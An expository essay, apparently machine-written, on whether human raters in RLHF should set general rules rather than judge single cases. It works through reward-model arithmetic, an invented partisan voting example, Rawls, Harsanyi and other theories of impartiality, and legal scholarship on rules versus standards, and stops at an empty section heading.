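# Asking human raters to set general rules instead of judging single cases

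## What raters of AI systems are asked, and what a rule-making question would change

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training AI systems on people's judgements of what those systems produce. The people who give these judgements are called raters or annotators. RLHF became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes it as now one part of post-training, a longer process in which developers turn a model that only continues text into a useful assistant.

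A rater usually sees one request and two possible answers, and picks the better answer. This is a case-by-case judgement, which covers one output or situation and doesn't commit the rater to anything about others. A developer could instead use a rule-making frame, meaning instructions that ask the rater what the system should do in every case of a kind. Philosophers and legal scholars have long argued about whether people decide more fairly when they set general rules than when they settle a single dispute. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) argued that theorists should look for fair principles that people can endorse despite their moral disagreements, rather than try to identify the true ones. Developers would like to know whether rule-making raters supply a more impartial and stable alignment target, which is whatever a system is trained to conform to, than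 case-by-case raters do.

### How comparisons become a reward model

Lambert describes the basic method in three steps. The developer trains a language model to follow requests, trains a reward model on preferences collected from human raters, and then optimises the language model against the reward model's scores. The reward model takes a request and an answer and returns a number. It stands in for the raters, who could never judge all the answers the last step generates.

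To connect scores with choices, developers commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. For two answers a and b to the same request,

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b))

where r is the score and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), a function that squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. A lead of 1 gives about 0.73 and a lead of 2 about 0.88. Only the gap matters, so adding 10 to both scores changes nothing.

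The developer estimates the scores from the raters' choices by adjusting the reward model to minimize a total penalty. Each recorded choice adds a penalty of ln(1 + e^(−(r(chosen) − r(rejected)))). The penalty is about 0.69 when the two scores tie, 0.13 when the chosen answer leads by 2, and 2.13 when it trails by 2. If a share p of the raters prefers a to b, the best-fitting gap r(a) − r(b) is ln(p/(1 − p)).

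Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that scoring answers from raters' judgments is a way of counting votes as well as a form of measurement. When raters disagree, a single score for each answer has to settle the disagreement, and the standard method treats the losing side's judgments as noise around a shared truth. Training the model on these scores can then enlarge a narrow lead. Developers typically maximise the score while penalising drift from the starting model, and a setting, β, determines how strongly training favours higher scores. In the ideal case, the trained model's odds of giving answer a rather than answer b are the starting model's odds multiplied by e^(β × gap), where the gap is a's score minus b's.

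### The questions raters get

Raters are usually asked some version of "which output is better", typically with limited instructions, according to *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025). This leaves them wide discretion over what "better" means. Some researchers explicitly ask raters what they themselves want. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), for example, participants chose the answer they would prefer to receive.

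*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) compares the instructions given to raters in several landmark projects. In 2022, OpenAI's researchers told raters to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". The researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they chose raters partly by how well the raters agreed with them. In the same year, Anthropic's researchers mostly let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. Coyne objects that a rater with instructions like OpenAI's cannot tell whether to report company policy, a personal view or the standards of the community. Raters will guess differently, which may explain part of the low agreement between them.

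Other wordings come closer to asking raters to legislate. One of Coyne's examples is "Do you think the system should not be able to produce this output?" This fits a view on which raters form a "mini-legislature" whose decisions bind the developer, though it still asks about only one output. In the user study of *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (2026), participants wrote down how an assistant ought to handle a contested request, assuming it served many kinds of people and wasn't tailored to them. The question excludes personal taste but still concerns a single request. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) draws on answers to a fully general question from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback whose participants scored particular answers and also wrote down which principles an AI should follow whatever its task.

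A constitution, which is a written set of principles for an AI system, starts from general statements of this last sort. OpenAI calls its own the Model Spec, and *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes it as a formal framework for model behaviour. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) explains the original method, Constitutional AI. People write the principles, and a language model reads a request, some principles and two answers, then chooses between the answers. Its choices train a reward model just as human choices would, so the formula above still applies, but people contribute a few sentences about many cases instead of many verdicts about one case each.

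*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) describes principle-guided supervision, in which human raters compare two answers by a named criterion, such as which is more harmful. This falls between judging single cases and setting general rules, because raters use a general criterion but still judge a single case.

### An invented example: campaign messages

Suppose that a volunteer for party A asks an assistant to write a campaign message, and a volunteer for party B asks for the same thing. For each request the raters compare two answers, one that writes the message and one that politely declines. There are ten raters. Six support party A, four support party B, and all of them would rather help their own side and turn the other away. (The parties, the raters and the votes are all invented.)

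Raters favor helping party A by 6 to 4 and oppose helping party B by the same margin. The best-fitting gap between helping and declining is therefore ln(6/4), about 0.41, for A and about −0.41 for B. If the starting model helps either party half the time, training with β = 1 gives a model that helps A 60% of the time and B 40%, matching the vote. With β = 5, the figures are 88% and 12%. The result is worse if the developer first replaces each vote with its majority winner, which Halpern and colleagues find many prominent projects do. The training data then omit the four dissenters on each request, so a 6–4 split looks the same as a unanimous vote.

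These raters judged two messages, and nobody asked them whether the assistant should favour party A. But a reward model is meant to extend judgements to answers that no rater has seen, so two verdicts (or, more realistically, several thousand like them) end up governing every later request of the kind. Case-by-case rating therefore makes rules by extrapolation, without anyone having looked at the rules and agreed to them.

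The same ten people could instead be asked whether the assistant should write campaign messages for any political party that asks. They could then choose to have it help both parties or neither, but no longer just one. We don't know enough about them to say which option would win.

This was due to the words "whichever party asks", not to the raters. If the six had drafted their own rule, they could have passed "help any party that won the last election", which is general in form but partisan in effect if A won. Their motives may not have improved either. A supporter of A might vote to help both parties because A has more volunteers to make use of the help.

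*IssueBench* (2025) tested AI writing assistance on political issues and found a Democrat-leaning bias on 20 American issues in every model it covered. The study could not determine the cause, but it mentions training towards widely shared aims such as fairness and kindness as a possible one. The invented vote could also produce such a bias, though it is unknown whether it has done so in any actual system.

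### What "impartial rule-making" bundles together

At least five conditions hide in the phrase, and an experimenter can vary each of them separately.

The campaign example isolates generality, meaning that the verdict covers every case of a kind. Ignorance of one's own position is a separate condition, which the philosopher John Rawls called the veil of ignorance, and it means choosing without knowing which place one will occupy. A rater could be ignorant in this sense about a single case, for instance by ruling on one message before learning which party they will be assigned to. A rater could also make a general rule while knowing which party they belong to, as the ten raters do.

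Having no stake in a question is different from not knowing what one's stake is, though the two are easy to confuse. A foreigner who will never live under either party knows their own position and gains nothing from the answer. Someone behind a veil of ignorance may gain or lose a great deal but can't tell which.

People can also decide either before any request arrives or after they have seen one. Those who decide early often don't know who will ask, but sometimes they do. For example, a supporter of party A can decide on Monday what the assistant should do with a message that party B will send on Friday.

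The fifth condition is comparing many cases at once. A rater who sees the requests from A and B side by side may notice that they are treating the two differently, even if the instructions allow it. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), a study of how survey design affects language models' answers, points to systematic differences between people's judgements when they evaluate options jointly and separately. A question about a rule encourages people to think through several cases. If their answers then change, the cause could be the comparison rather than the generality of the question.

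Generality and ignorance are the pair most worth keeping apart, because the strongest claims for impartial choice concern ignorance while the proposal to make raters into legislators concerns generality. Crossing them gives four situations:

| | Own position known | Own position hidden |
|---|---|---|
| **Single case** | A supporter of A judges one request for a campaign message | A person judges one request before learning which party they will belong to |
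| **Rule** | A supporter of A decides whether the assistant helps parties in general | A person decides whether the assistant helps parties in general before learning which party they will belong to |

Ordinary rating belongs in the "single case, position known" cell, because the rater sees one request and knows their own politics and tastes. Later sections place each experiment in one of the four cells. Experiments in the same cell may still differ in stake, timing or the number of cases shown.

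### Measuring impartiality and stability

A judge is impartial, in the sense used here, if the verdict stays the same when the parties are swapped or when the judge's own place among them changes. Researchers already test AI systems by swapping the parties. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tested models on 1,350 pairs of requests, each on one topic from opposing political sides, and scored whether the two responses showed similar depth and engagement. Scores ranged from 66% for Llama 4 to 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even spotting unequal treatment takes judgement. In a similar exercise, human graders agreed with each other 85% of the time, while two AI graders from different companies agreed 92% of the time.

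The same method works on raters. Researchers can show each rater a message for A and a matching message for B, and count how often the verdict changes. For the ten invented raters, it changes every time. A bigger or better balanced pool would not fix this. With five supporters of each party, the totals would tie, but all ten raters would still be partisan. Counting every rater equally does not help either. Conitzer and colleagues call a voting rule anonymous if its result stays the same when two voters swap ballots. The 6–4 votes meet this condition, which treats raters equally but does not ensure fairness between the parties.

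A rule for "whichever party asks" passes the party swap automatically, whatever the people who chose it were thinking. To show that rule-making changes how people think, and not just the options they are given, a study has to swap the judge's own position. It could test whether supporters of the larger and smaller parties choose the same rule, or whether the same person would keep the rule after changing sides.

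A verdict is stable if it stays the same later, under different wording, or with a different rater. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 10 participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. Where the original preference had been slight, they did so in 17 of 29 cases. The sample is tiny, but larger datasets also contain sharp reversals. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found a participant in the PRISM dataset who scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

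Ghafouri and colleagues studied the effect of rewording with PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful a request is from 0 to 100. When two requests meant the same thing, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a rephrased version. The 16.7% figure rests on only three pairs of requests, which the researchers themselves judged to be equivalent. A greater worry is that errors may not average out. The less consistent half of the raters scored requests about 13 points less harmful than the other half did, and filtering out highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts.

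Agreement between raters does not always match the other two measures. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people judged how similar two AI answers were. They were highly consistent with themselves when the same pair came back later in reverse order, but their agreement with one another on overall similarity was only 0.37 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Coyne argues that agreement is the wrong test when raters are there to represent a divided public, because their disagreement is then part of what the developer wanted to learn.

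A rater's judgments can be stable without being impartial, or the reverse. A rater who always sides with party A will give the same answers on a retest but is not impartial. One who tosses a coin favours neither party but will often give different answers the second time. Asking raters to set rules might therefore improve one property without changing the other. It might also raise agreement about rules but not about cases, since ten people can all accept "treat both parties fairly" and still disagree about the first message they see.

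## Philosophical arguments that choosing rules makes people impartial

In the eighteenth century, David Hume asked how people who mostly pursue their own interests agree on so many moral judgements. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, his answer was that anyone can set those interests aside in imagination and judge as a "judicious spectator" would. Some twentieth-century writers wanted to rely less on goodwill, and described situations in which even a self-interested person would have reason to choose fairly.

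The philosopher John Rawls and the economist John Harsanyi made the chooser impartial by hiding the chooser's own position. James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, who applied economics to politics, argued that people who choose a lasting general rule cannot see their own position clearly even when nothing is hidden. A developer who asks raters for rules without hiding anything from them has to rely on Buchanan and Tullock's argument.

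### Rawls's original position

Rawls was looking for principles to govern a society's basic institutions, such as its constitution and its property law. He imagined the members of the society agreeing on them in what he called the original position. His argument runs roughly like this:

1. If the parties to an agreement stand in a fair position towards each other and have all the relevant information, whatever principles they agree on are fair.
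2. People who know their own wealth, race, sex or talents can press for principles that suit them.
3. Those facts have no bearing on what justice requires, so a fair agreement has to leave them out. The parties choose behind a veil of ignorance.
4. Behind the veil, each party might turn out to hold any position, and so has to care what a principle does to all of them.
5. The parties would therefore choose equal basic liberties, fair equality of opportunity, and the "difference principle", under which economic inequalities must benefit the worst-off as much as possible.

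John Locke's older theory shows why Rawls didn't want people to know who they are when they choose rules. Locke also imagined free and equal people agreeing on a government, but his people know whether they own property. On Rawls's reading, men of property could then get everyone else to accept a constitution under which only men of property vote.

The parties in Rawls's original position try to do as well as they can for themselves and the people they care about. They don't have to be kind, because the veil of ignorance turns this aim into concern for every position. Their agreement is imaginary, so nobody has to meet. Ronald Dworkin objected that an imaginary agreement binds no one, and the reply on Rawls's behalf is that he never meant it to. He offered the original position as a way for people to work out what they already believe about justice.

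Rawls required principles to be general, which rules out proper names and "rigged definite descriptions", and he separately imposed the veil of ignorance. Locke's example suggests why Rawls needed both. The rule "Men with a certain amount of property may vote" names nobody and covers every future election, but men with enough property know they gain from it.

### Harsanyi's impartial observer

Harsanyi also began with a chooser who doesn't know their own position, but he treated the choice as a gamble. Mongin (2001), in *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics*, reconstructs the argument, which the economist William Vickrey had sketched in 1945:

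1. A moral judgement about society is a preference that someone forms impartially.
2. People form preferences impartially when they don't know which position they will occupy.
3. Someone who doesn't know this should give every position the same probability.
4. A rational person facing a gamble ranks the options by expected utility, which is the utility of each outcome multiplied by its probability and added up.
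5. An impartial person therefore ranks societies by average utility, (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ)/n, where n is the number of positions.

Harsanyi thought this followed "without any additional ethical postulates", in a passage quoted in *Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism*. Mongin disagrees, and counts three assumptions beyond the theory of rational choice. One is equal probability, which is easy to attack because knowing nothing about the odds is different from knowing that they are equal. Another is that the observer must judge each position by the tastes of the person who holds it. A poor monk's life might look dreadful to an observer who likes restaurants, but the observer must rate it as the monk does.

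The remaining assumption is that all observers compare lives in the same way. If they don't, each ends up with a different formula, and two perfectly impartial people can rank the same societies differently. So even raters behind a veil might disagree.

### Rawls and Harsanyi on the same four positions

Suppose that a chooser behind a veil must pick one of two principles for sharing out some good among four positions. (The amounts are invented.)

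| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Principle M** | 2 | 6 | 12 | 20 | 10 |
| **Principle P** | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 9 |

*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) summarises a dispute about how people would choose behind the veil. Rawls expected them to follow maximin, which means making the worst outcome as good as possible, while Harsanyi expected them to maximise the overall return. Maximin favours P because its worst outcome is 6, compared with 2 for M, but the plain average favours M, by 10 to 9.

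But Harsanyi's formula averages utility, and an extra unit usually matters less to someone who already has a lot. This is commonly expressed with logarithmic utility, which makes going from 2 to 4 worth as much as going from 10 to 20. The average for M becomes (ln 2 + ln 6 + ln 12 + ln 20)/4, or about 1.99, and the average for P about 2.16, so Harsanyi's observer now chooses P too. With square roots, which shrink large amounts less, P still has a slightly higher average, 2.98 to 2.95. People who choose P behind a veil may therefore be following either theory, which matters when interpreting experiments on what people choose there.

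The two theories still give different results in other cases. Maximin ranks a principle that gives all four positions 3 above M, because the worst-off position gets 3 instead of 2, even though the other three positions lose at least half of what they had under M. Harsanyi's observer still chooses M, because the new principle's logarithmic average is only 1.10, which is lower than M's.

Changing the probabilities also changes the answer. A pessimist who gives the four positions chances of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% expects 7 units from M and 8 from P, and so picks P even without using logarithms. Mongin explores a version of the theory in which observers may hold unequal probabilities. Rawls refused to use probabilities at all.

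Harsanyi and Rawls disagree partly about how much the veil should hide. Harsanyi's veil hides only which person the observer will be, so the observer still knows everyone's desires and circumstances. Rawls's parties don't even know what their society is like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends the thicker veil with the example of a segregated society, where many people have racially prejudiced desires. An observer who gives equal weight to every desire counts the prejudiced ones too, so the verdict is impartial in a sense but reflects the society's injustice.

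Ignorance can also lead to harsh treatment of the people who need help most. *Egalitarianism against the Veil of Ignorance* extends Harsanyi's argument and arrives at a rule that would take resources away from disabled people. To see how maximising average utility can favour this, suppose two people share 10 units and an illness halves the utility one of them gets from any amount, so that the healthy person's utility is √x and the ill person's is ½√x. The average is highest when the healthy person gets 8 units and the ill person 2. An observer with an equal chance of being either person would prefer this split, even though it gives less to the person who was already worse off.

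### How a lasting rule could hide the chooser's interests

*The Calculus of Consent* (Buchanan and Tullock, 1962) analyzes, without an imaginary veil, how a self-interested person would choose a community's voting rules, particularly the share of members who must agree before the community acts. A low share exposes the person to decisions that others make at their expense, while a high share leads to prolonged bargaining. The person chooses the share that minimizes the sum of these two expected costs.

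The chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* explains why the choice of rules should turn out fair. A constitution governs a long series of later decisions, and the person choosing it can't tell which ones they will win. They expect to be in the majority sometimes but not always, so self-interest leads them to choose rules that would suit someone whose preferences were assigned at random. Buchanan and Tullock compare this to players discussing the rules of a game before anyone has seen the cards.

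Buchanan and Tullock also set out the conditions that must hold for someone to back a partisan rule instead. The person must foresee which issues will come up and how some of them will turn out under the generally best rule. They must dislike some of those outcomes and know of another rule that would improve them. The improvement must outweigh their losses on all other issues under the new rule, and the rest of the community must accept that rule. Buchanan and Tullock granted that people often have the necessary foresight about some issues, but argued that the last two conditions are hard to meet.

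Raters can easily overcome the second of these obstacles, because a developer who counts votes needs only a majority, whereas Buchanan and Tullock assumed that a constitution needs unanimous consent. In the campaign example, A's six supporters could pass a partisan rule without the consent of B's four. Buchanan and Tullock also conceded that their analysis has little relevance to a society split into fixed camps, one of which is already dominant, though they thought that some movement between the camps would be enough to make it relevant.

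### Rules written to suit their authors

The partisan rule from the campaign example, "help any party that won the last election", uses a rigged description of the incumbent. Whether A's supporters would want to pass it while A is in office depends on how long they expect the rule to last.

Suppose there are only two parties. Compared with a rule of helping both, the incumbent rule is worth 2 points a term to the governing party's supporters and costs the other side's supporters 3. If each election changes the government with probability q, the chance that A is in office after t elections is

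½ + ½(1 − 2q)^t

If q is 40%, A is certain to govern in the first term and has a 60% chance of governing in the second and a 52% chance in the third. A supporter of A can expect to gain 2 points in the first term, nothing in the second, and to lose 0.4 in the third and nearly half a point in each later term. A's supporters therefore gain overall from the incumbent rule if it lasts six terms or fewer, but would do better with a rule that helps both parties if it lasts seven or more.

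The supporters are just as selfish in the seventh term as in the first, but they can foresee less, which is the effect Buchanan and Tullock described. The effect takes seven terms to appear, even though the government changes hands at almost every other election. If q, the chance of such a change, is only 10%, the incumbent rule benefits the supporters over any period up to 24 terms. A rater who expects the developer to rewrite its guidelines before the next election is still in the first term and can foresee whom the rule will favor.

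So choosing general rules makes people impartial only if the rule lasts, people's fortunes change while it is in force, and nobody can impose it alone. A developer could create some of these conditions, for instance by requiring a supermajority, but can't create any of them through the wording of a question to raters.

### The universalisation test

In another tradition, people check their judgement by applying it to everyone. Immanuel Kant held that one should act only on a principle that one could will to be a universal law. In his example, a man who needs money considers borrowing it by promising to repay it, knowing that he won't. If everyone in need did the same, nobody would believe such promises and the plan would stop working. Gabriel mentions a Kantian approach to AI that would admit only principles we could rationally will as universal law.

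The philosopher R. M. Hare made the swap of positions explicit in *Freedom and Reason* (1963). In his example, A owes money to B, and B owes money to C, in a place where creditors may send debtors to prison. B is inclined to say that he ought to have A locked up. If he means this as a moral judgement, he must judge every similar case the same way, and so must also say that C ought to have him locked up. Most people in B's position will then reconsider their judgement about A.

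Someone could try to cheat the test with a tailor-made principle, such as "anyone with fingerprints like mine may break a promise". Hare answered that they must imagine someone else having those fingerprints and breaking a promise to *them*. If they object to that, they have to give up the principle. But a fanatical supporter of A might sincerely agree that an assistant should refuse to help B, and that it should have refused them too if they had supported B. Hare conceded that this person is consistent and that the test cannot change their mind. He thought that few such people exist, and that most partisans haven't imagined themselves on the other side.

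Hare also argued that a judgement can be universal without being general. "Decline a message like this one, whoever sends it" applies to every sender but can still be extremely specific. A rater can so apply his test to a single request, by asking whether they would give the same verdict if the other party had sent it and they supported that party. If imagining this swap is what makes people fairer, developers could ask raters to do it without asking them to write rules.

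### More than one kind of impartiality

Being impartial in one respect doesn't make a person impartial in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a woman who picks an accountant on her friends' advice. She may ignore the candidates' age, sex and schooling and still be thinking only of herself.

Mongin finds a similar ambiguity in Harsanyi's argument. Harsanyi treats impartiality as not knowing one's position, while many of his readers also take it to mean treating people equally. The case of the ill person with 2 units shows how much these can differ. In *Whose impartiality?* (2010), Aguiar, Becker and Miller distinguish three ways of producing impartial choices. The veil of ignorance hides the chooser's own stake, while the impartial spectator and the ideal observer are third parties. The veil therefore models only one kind of impartiality, and a rater with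 no interest in the outcome is closer to an ideal observer than to one of Rawls's parties.

In *The varieties of impartiality, or, would an egalitarian endorse the veil?*, Bruner and Lindauer (2020) asked experimental subjects how attractive they found various descriptions of the original position. They concluded that no single choice situation can play the role that social contract theorists wanted it to play. They also found no robust link between the principles and the choice situations that people ranked highly, so an egalitarian won't necessarily favour the veil. These findings count against giving the veil special authority, but they don't show whether it makes people fairer, since a procedure can do that without appealing to them.

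*X-Phi and Impartiality Thought Experiments* (Paulo and Pölzler, 2020) suggests a way to test whether the veil of ignorance makes people more impartial. Without the veil, people with low incomes will probably lean towards principles that favour low incomes, and richer people towards principles that favour high ones. If the veil does make people more impartial, that pattern should be weaker behind it. Researchers could use the same comparison to test whether asking people to set general rules, without a veil, also makes them more impartial.

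### The particularist objection

Jonathan Dancy, the best-known defender of moral particularism, doubts that general principles can capture what matters in every case. He argues that a fact that counts in favour of an action in one situation may count for nothing in another. For example, the fact that I borrowed a book from you is normally a reason to give it back to you, but it stops being one if I find out that you stole the book from the library.

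A particularist will expect a principle to fail even after it is improved, for example to "return borrowed things to their rightful owner". Take the rule that an assistant should help any party that asks for a campaign message. One party asks for a message giving its opponents' voters the wrong polling date, so the drafters add an exception for deception. Then a novelist asks for the same message for a chapter about a stolen election. The drafters now need another exception, and nobody has shown that the list ever ends.

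A better reply is that a rule can be worth having even if it is sometimes wrong, as long as it does better than the people who would otherwise decide, some of whom are partisans. Lawyers call a rule over-inclusive when it covers cases it shouldn't. A community may accept some of those mistakes in return for predictable decisions that don't depend on who is judging. This reply is compatible with Dancy's claim about morality and disputes only what follows from it for institutions. On this view, the choice between rules and case-by-case judgment depends on how bad the rule's mistakes are and how biased the judges would be without it, and philosophy alone can't settle either question.

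### Gabriel's proposal for AI

In his 2020 article, Gabriel suggested choosing principles for AI from behind a veil of ignorance, where people don't know who they are or which beliefs they hold. He expected them to agree that AI should be safe and should not do things that benefit nobody. More tentatively, he thought they would want opportunities for human control and would oppose large gaps between those who gain from AI and those who lose. The strongest form of this objection to large gaps would mean that an AI system must benefit the world's worst-off people to count as aligned. He also expected people to choose different principles for a personal assistant than for a system that runs public services.

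These are predictions about a thought experiment. The proposal also both asks a general question and hides people's own positions from them, so if it worked, it wouldn't show that the general question alone was enough to make people impartial.

Gabriel has separate reasons for preferring principles to a collection of preferences. A principle can let users direct an assistant within fixed limits. It can take account of rights and of how well off people are relative to one another, which a simple total cannot. It can also cover animals, the natural world and people not yet born, even though none of them can give ratings.

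Weidinger and colleagues, a group that includes Gabriel, add that people can understand a principle more easily than a large dataset of case-by-case choices, and so can debate it and endorse or reject it. In the campaign example, if a developer published the rule "help party A and turn party B away", B's supporters would quickly object, but they would have much more trouble finding that rule in several thousand comparisons of single messages. In *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Gabriel ties this to Rawls's condition of publicity, which requires that citizens can know and accept the grounds of their institutions. He concludes that developers of AI for important public uses have a duty to test their systems and explain in plain terms how they perform.

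These points concern what the public can do with a principle after someone has chosen it. Even a partisan's rule is easier to challenge when it is written down, so the argument for readable principles holds whether or not choosing rules makes people more impartial.

Gabriel points out that people can agree on readable principles and still disagree about what they mean. He cites an analysis of 84 AI ethics documents that found they converged on five principles, including transparency, privacy, and justice and fairness. But the documents differed over what the principles meant and how to carry them out. For example, two people can both endorse "fairness" when one means only that an AI system should be free of harmful bias and the other also cares about who gets richer because of it.

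## Legal scholarship on rules, standards and law made from single cases

Two people who endorse "fairness" but mean different things by it have agreed on what lawyers call a standard, which gets its content when somebody applies it. "Drive at a reasonable speed" is a standard, because a police officer or judge decides afterwards what was reasonable on that road in that weather. "Drive no faster than 55 miles per hour" is a rule, because lawmakers set the limit in advance.

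Legal scholars have long asked when a rule is worth writing, and whether people write better rules with a real dispute in front of them. Most of their answers rest on argument and findings from psychology. An exception is criminal sentencing in US federal courts, where researchers have measured how much judges differ with and without binding rules.

### When a rule is worth writing

Kaplow (1992) compares the costs of rules and standards in *Rules Versus Standards*. A rule usually costs more to create, because lawmakers have to investigate the problem and settle the answer in advance. A standard usually costs more to use, because people deciding how to act and the officials who later judge them have to work out what it requires.

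Suppose that drafting a norm takes F hours and applying it takes a hours per case. Over n cases the norm costs F + an hours. A rule is then cheaper than a standard once

n > (F_rule − F_standard) / (a_standard − a_rule)

In an invented example, a rule takes 500 hours to write and a standard takes 50, while each case takes 0.1 hours under the rule and 0.4 under the standard. The rule takes 450 more hours to write but saves 0.3 hours per case, so it saves time overall after 1,500 cases. For 200 cases, the rule takes 520 hours in total and the standard 130, while for 10,000 cases the rule takes 1,500 hours and the standard 4,050.

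Only some of the situations in which a law matters reach court. If ten people check whether their plans are lawful for every one who ends up in court, and the rule saves each of them 0.1 hours, the saving per court case rises from 0.3 hours to 1.3. The rule then saves time overall after about 350 cases. Kaplow adds that people are more likely to follow a rule because they can more easily find out what it requires. Under a standard, they may have to guess what a judge will later think.

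### Adding the cost of mistakes

A rule can be easy to apply and still give bad results. Frederick Schauer's *Do Cases Make Bad Law?* (2006) gives an example from American securities law, which restricts quick resales by anyone who owns more than 10% of a company's shares in order to stop trading on inside information. The rule is over-inclusive because it restricts an owner of 10.01% who has no inside information. It is also under-inclusive, since it doesn't cover an insider who owns 9.99%.

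People applying a standard make mistakes too. They may misjudge the facts, favour one side or understand the standard differently from their colleagues. To include both sorts of mistake, let e be the share of cases that come out wrong and k the harm of a wrong result, measured in hours so that it can be added to the other costs. Each case now costs a + ek. With k set at 10 hours, the break-even point moves a long way:

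| Wrong results under the rule | Wrong results under the standard | Cost per case, rule | Cost per case, standard | The rule pays after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3% | 0.6 hours | 0.7 hours | 4,500 cases |
| 5% | 8% | 0.6 hours | 1.2 hours | 750 cases |
| 7% | 3% | 0.8 hours | 0.7 hours | never |

In the bottom row, the rule does worse than the standard however many cases there are, because the harm from its extra mistakes outweighs the time it saves. In the middle row, the same drafting effort is soon worthwhile because the people applying the standard are unreliable. The reply to Dancy left open this trade-off between a rule's mistakes and a judge's bias, and we can't resolve it from these sums without real error rates.

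Kaplow also warns against assuming that rules are simple and standards are complex. Lawmakers can write a detailed rule, with different speed limits for rain, darkness and heavy lorries, and a judge can apply a standard crudely. Much of the over- and under-inclusion that people blame on rules comes from their simplicity.

Suppose the drafters in the table's top row spend another 500 hours on exceptions. Wrong results fall from 5% to 2%, and each case takes 0.15 hours to decide instead of 0.1. Counting mistakes, the detailed rule takes 0.35 hours a case, and its total time falls below the standard's after about 2,700 cases, compared with 4,500 for the simple rule. The simple rule never takes the least total time of the three, because the standard takes less before 2,700 cases and the detailed rule takes less afterwards. A study that compares a one-line rule with careful individual judgement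 could therefore make rules look worse than they need to be.

### Schauer's case against cases

Much of the law in England, the United States and some other countries is common law, which judges make while settling disputes. A judge decides who wins and gives a reason, and later courts treat that reason as binding or at least give it weight. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes saw it as a merit of this method that it "decides the case first and determines the principle afterwards". The usual defence of this method is that a real dispute shows lawmakers how their rule will affect people, which they could otherwise only guess.

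Schauer argues that the real dispute may do more to mislead the judge than to inform her. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Anyone who makes a rule has to estimate what the cases it will govern are going to look like.
2. A judge makes this estimate with one case in front of her, which may not be typical.
3. People tend to treat a vivid or recent example as typical.
4. The judge will therefore often write a rule that suits the case before her and does badly in many of the others.

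The third step relies on research in psychology. People overestimate how common something is when an example comes easily to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. A homeowner buying insurance will worry more about the risk of a hurricane in the next ten years if there was one last week. The first example also serves as an anchor from which people adjust too little, and experimenters have found this effect even after warning people about it. Finally, an example draws attention to its striking features, so a judge who deliberately thinks of other cases may mostly think of ones that share those features.

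An obvious objection is that one example is still better than none, since last week's hurricane does give the homeowner some information. Schauer answers that the people in these experiments also had whatever useful information the example contained, and still made worse estimates. This answer is reasonable for estimates of frequency but less convincing for law, where a dispute can reveal a consequence that nobody had thought of. Experiments on hurricanes and car repairs don't test for that.

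Schauer thinks the problem is worse because the judge must also decide the case. A judge who wants the right party to win can easily choose whichever rule most directly produces that result. She could instead adopt a better rule and let the wrong party win, but few judges would want to justify that to the party who should have won.

One of Schauer's examples is *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964). An Alabama official had won a large libel award against the newspaper in a dispute over the civil rights movement. The US Supreme Court, which had hardly considered libel before, reversed the award and made it very hard for public officials to win such suits. Schauer doubts that the same judges would have written so strong a rule if someone had simply asked them for a rule about libel. He notes that no other country had adopted the rule in the following forty years. That could also reflect different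 traditions of free speech, so it is weak evidence that the facts of the case led to the strong rule.

In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), a cleaner example, the Court had to say when judges should admit expert testimony. The expert blamed a tyre's failure on its design, although the tyre was bald and had been badly repaired several times. The Court produced a rule well suited to keeping out bogus experts, without any serious data on how many experts are bogus. Schauer concedes that his own cases may be unrepresentative, and claims only that they prove the distortion can happen.

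### Which cases come back

Defenders of the common law reply that judges can correct a bad rule when the next case arrives. But the cases that reach court aren't a random sample. If a rule gives the right result 99% of the time and people mostly sue over the other 1%, judges will mostly see its failures and may change a rule that was working well.

Suppose that a rule governs 100,000 events and gets 1,000 of them wrong. Half of the people it wrongs go to court, and so does one in a thousand of the others, because some people will sue over anything. The court sees 500 failures and 99 successes. A rule that is right 99% of the time now appears to be wrong in 83% of cases. (The proportions who sue are invented.)

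A bad rule can also survive because it clearly settles who will win, which leaves the likely loser little reason to pay for a lawsuit. Disputes reach court mainly when both sides think they have a chance, so judges mostly hear cases where it is unclear how the rule applies and seldom get to reconsider its core. As a modest remedy, Schauer suggests that judges could decide the first few on narrow grounds and wait to announce a general rule until they have seen a wider range of cases.

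Schauer doesn't conclude that legislatures do better overall. Legislators also react to vivid cases, and sometimes name the law after the victim. Megan's Law, on notifying communities about sex offenders, followed the murder of a seven-year-old girl. A lawmaker with no real case to consider will probably imagine one, perhaps an odd one. Schauer suspects that real cases mislead people more than imagined ones, especially when people have to resolve them, but he offers this as a hypothesis for others to test.

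### An experiment on libel and the internet

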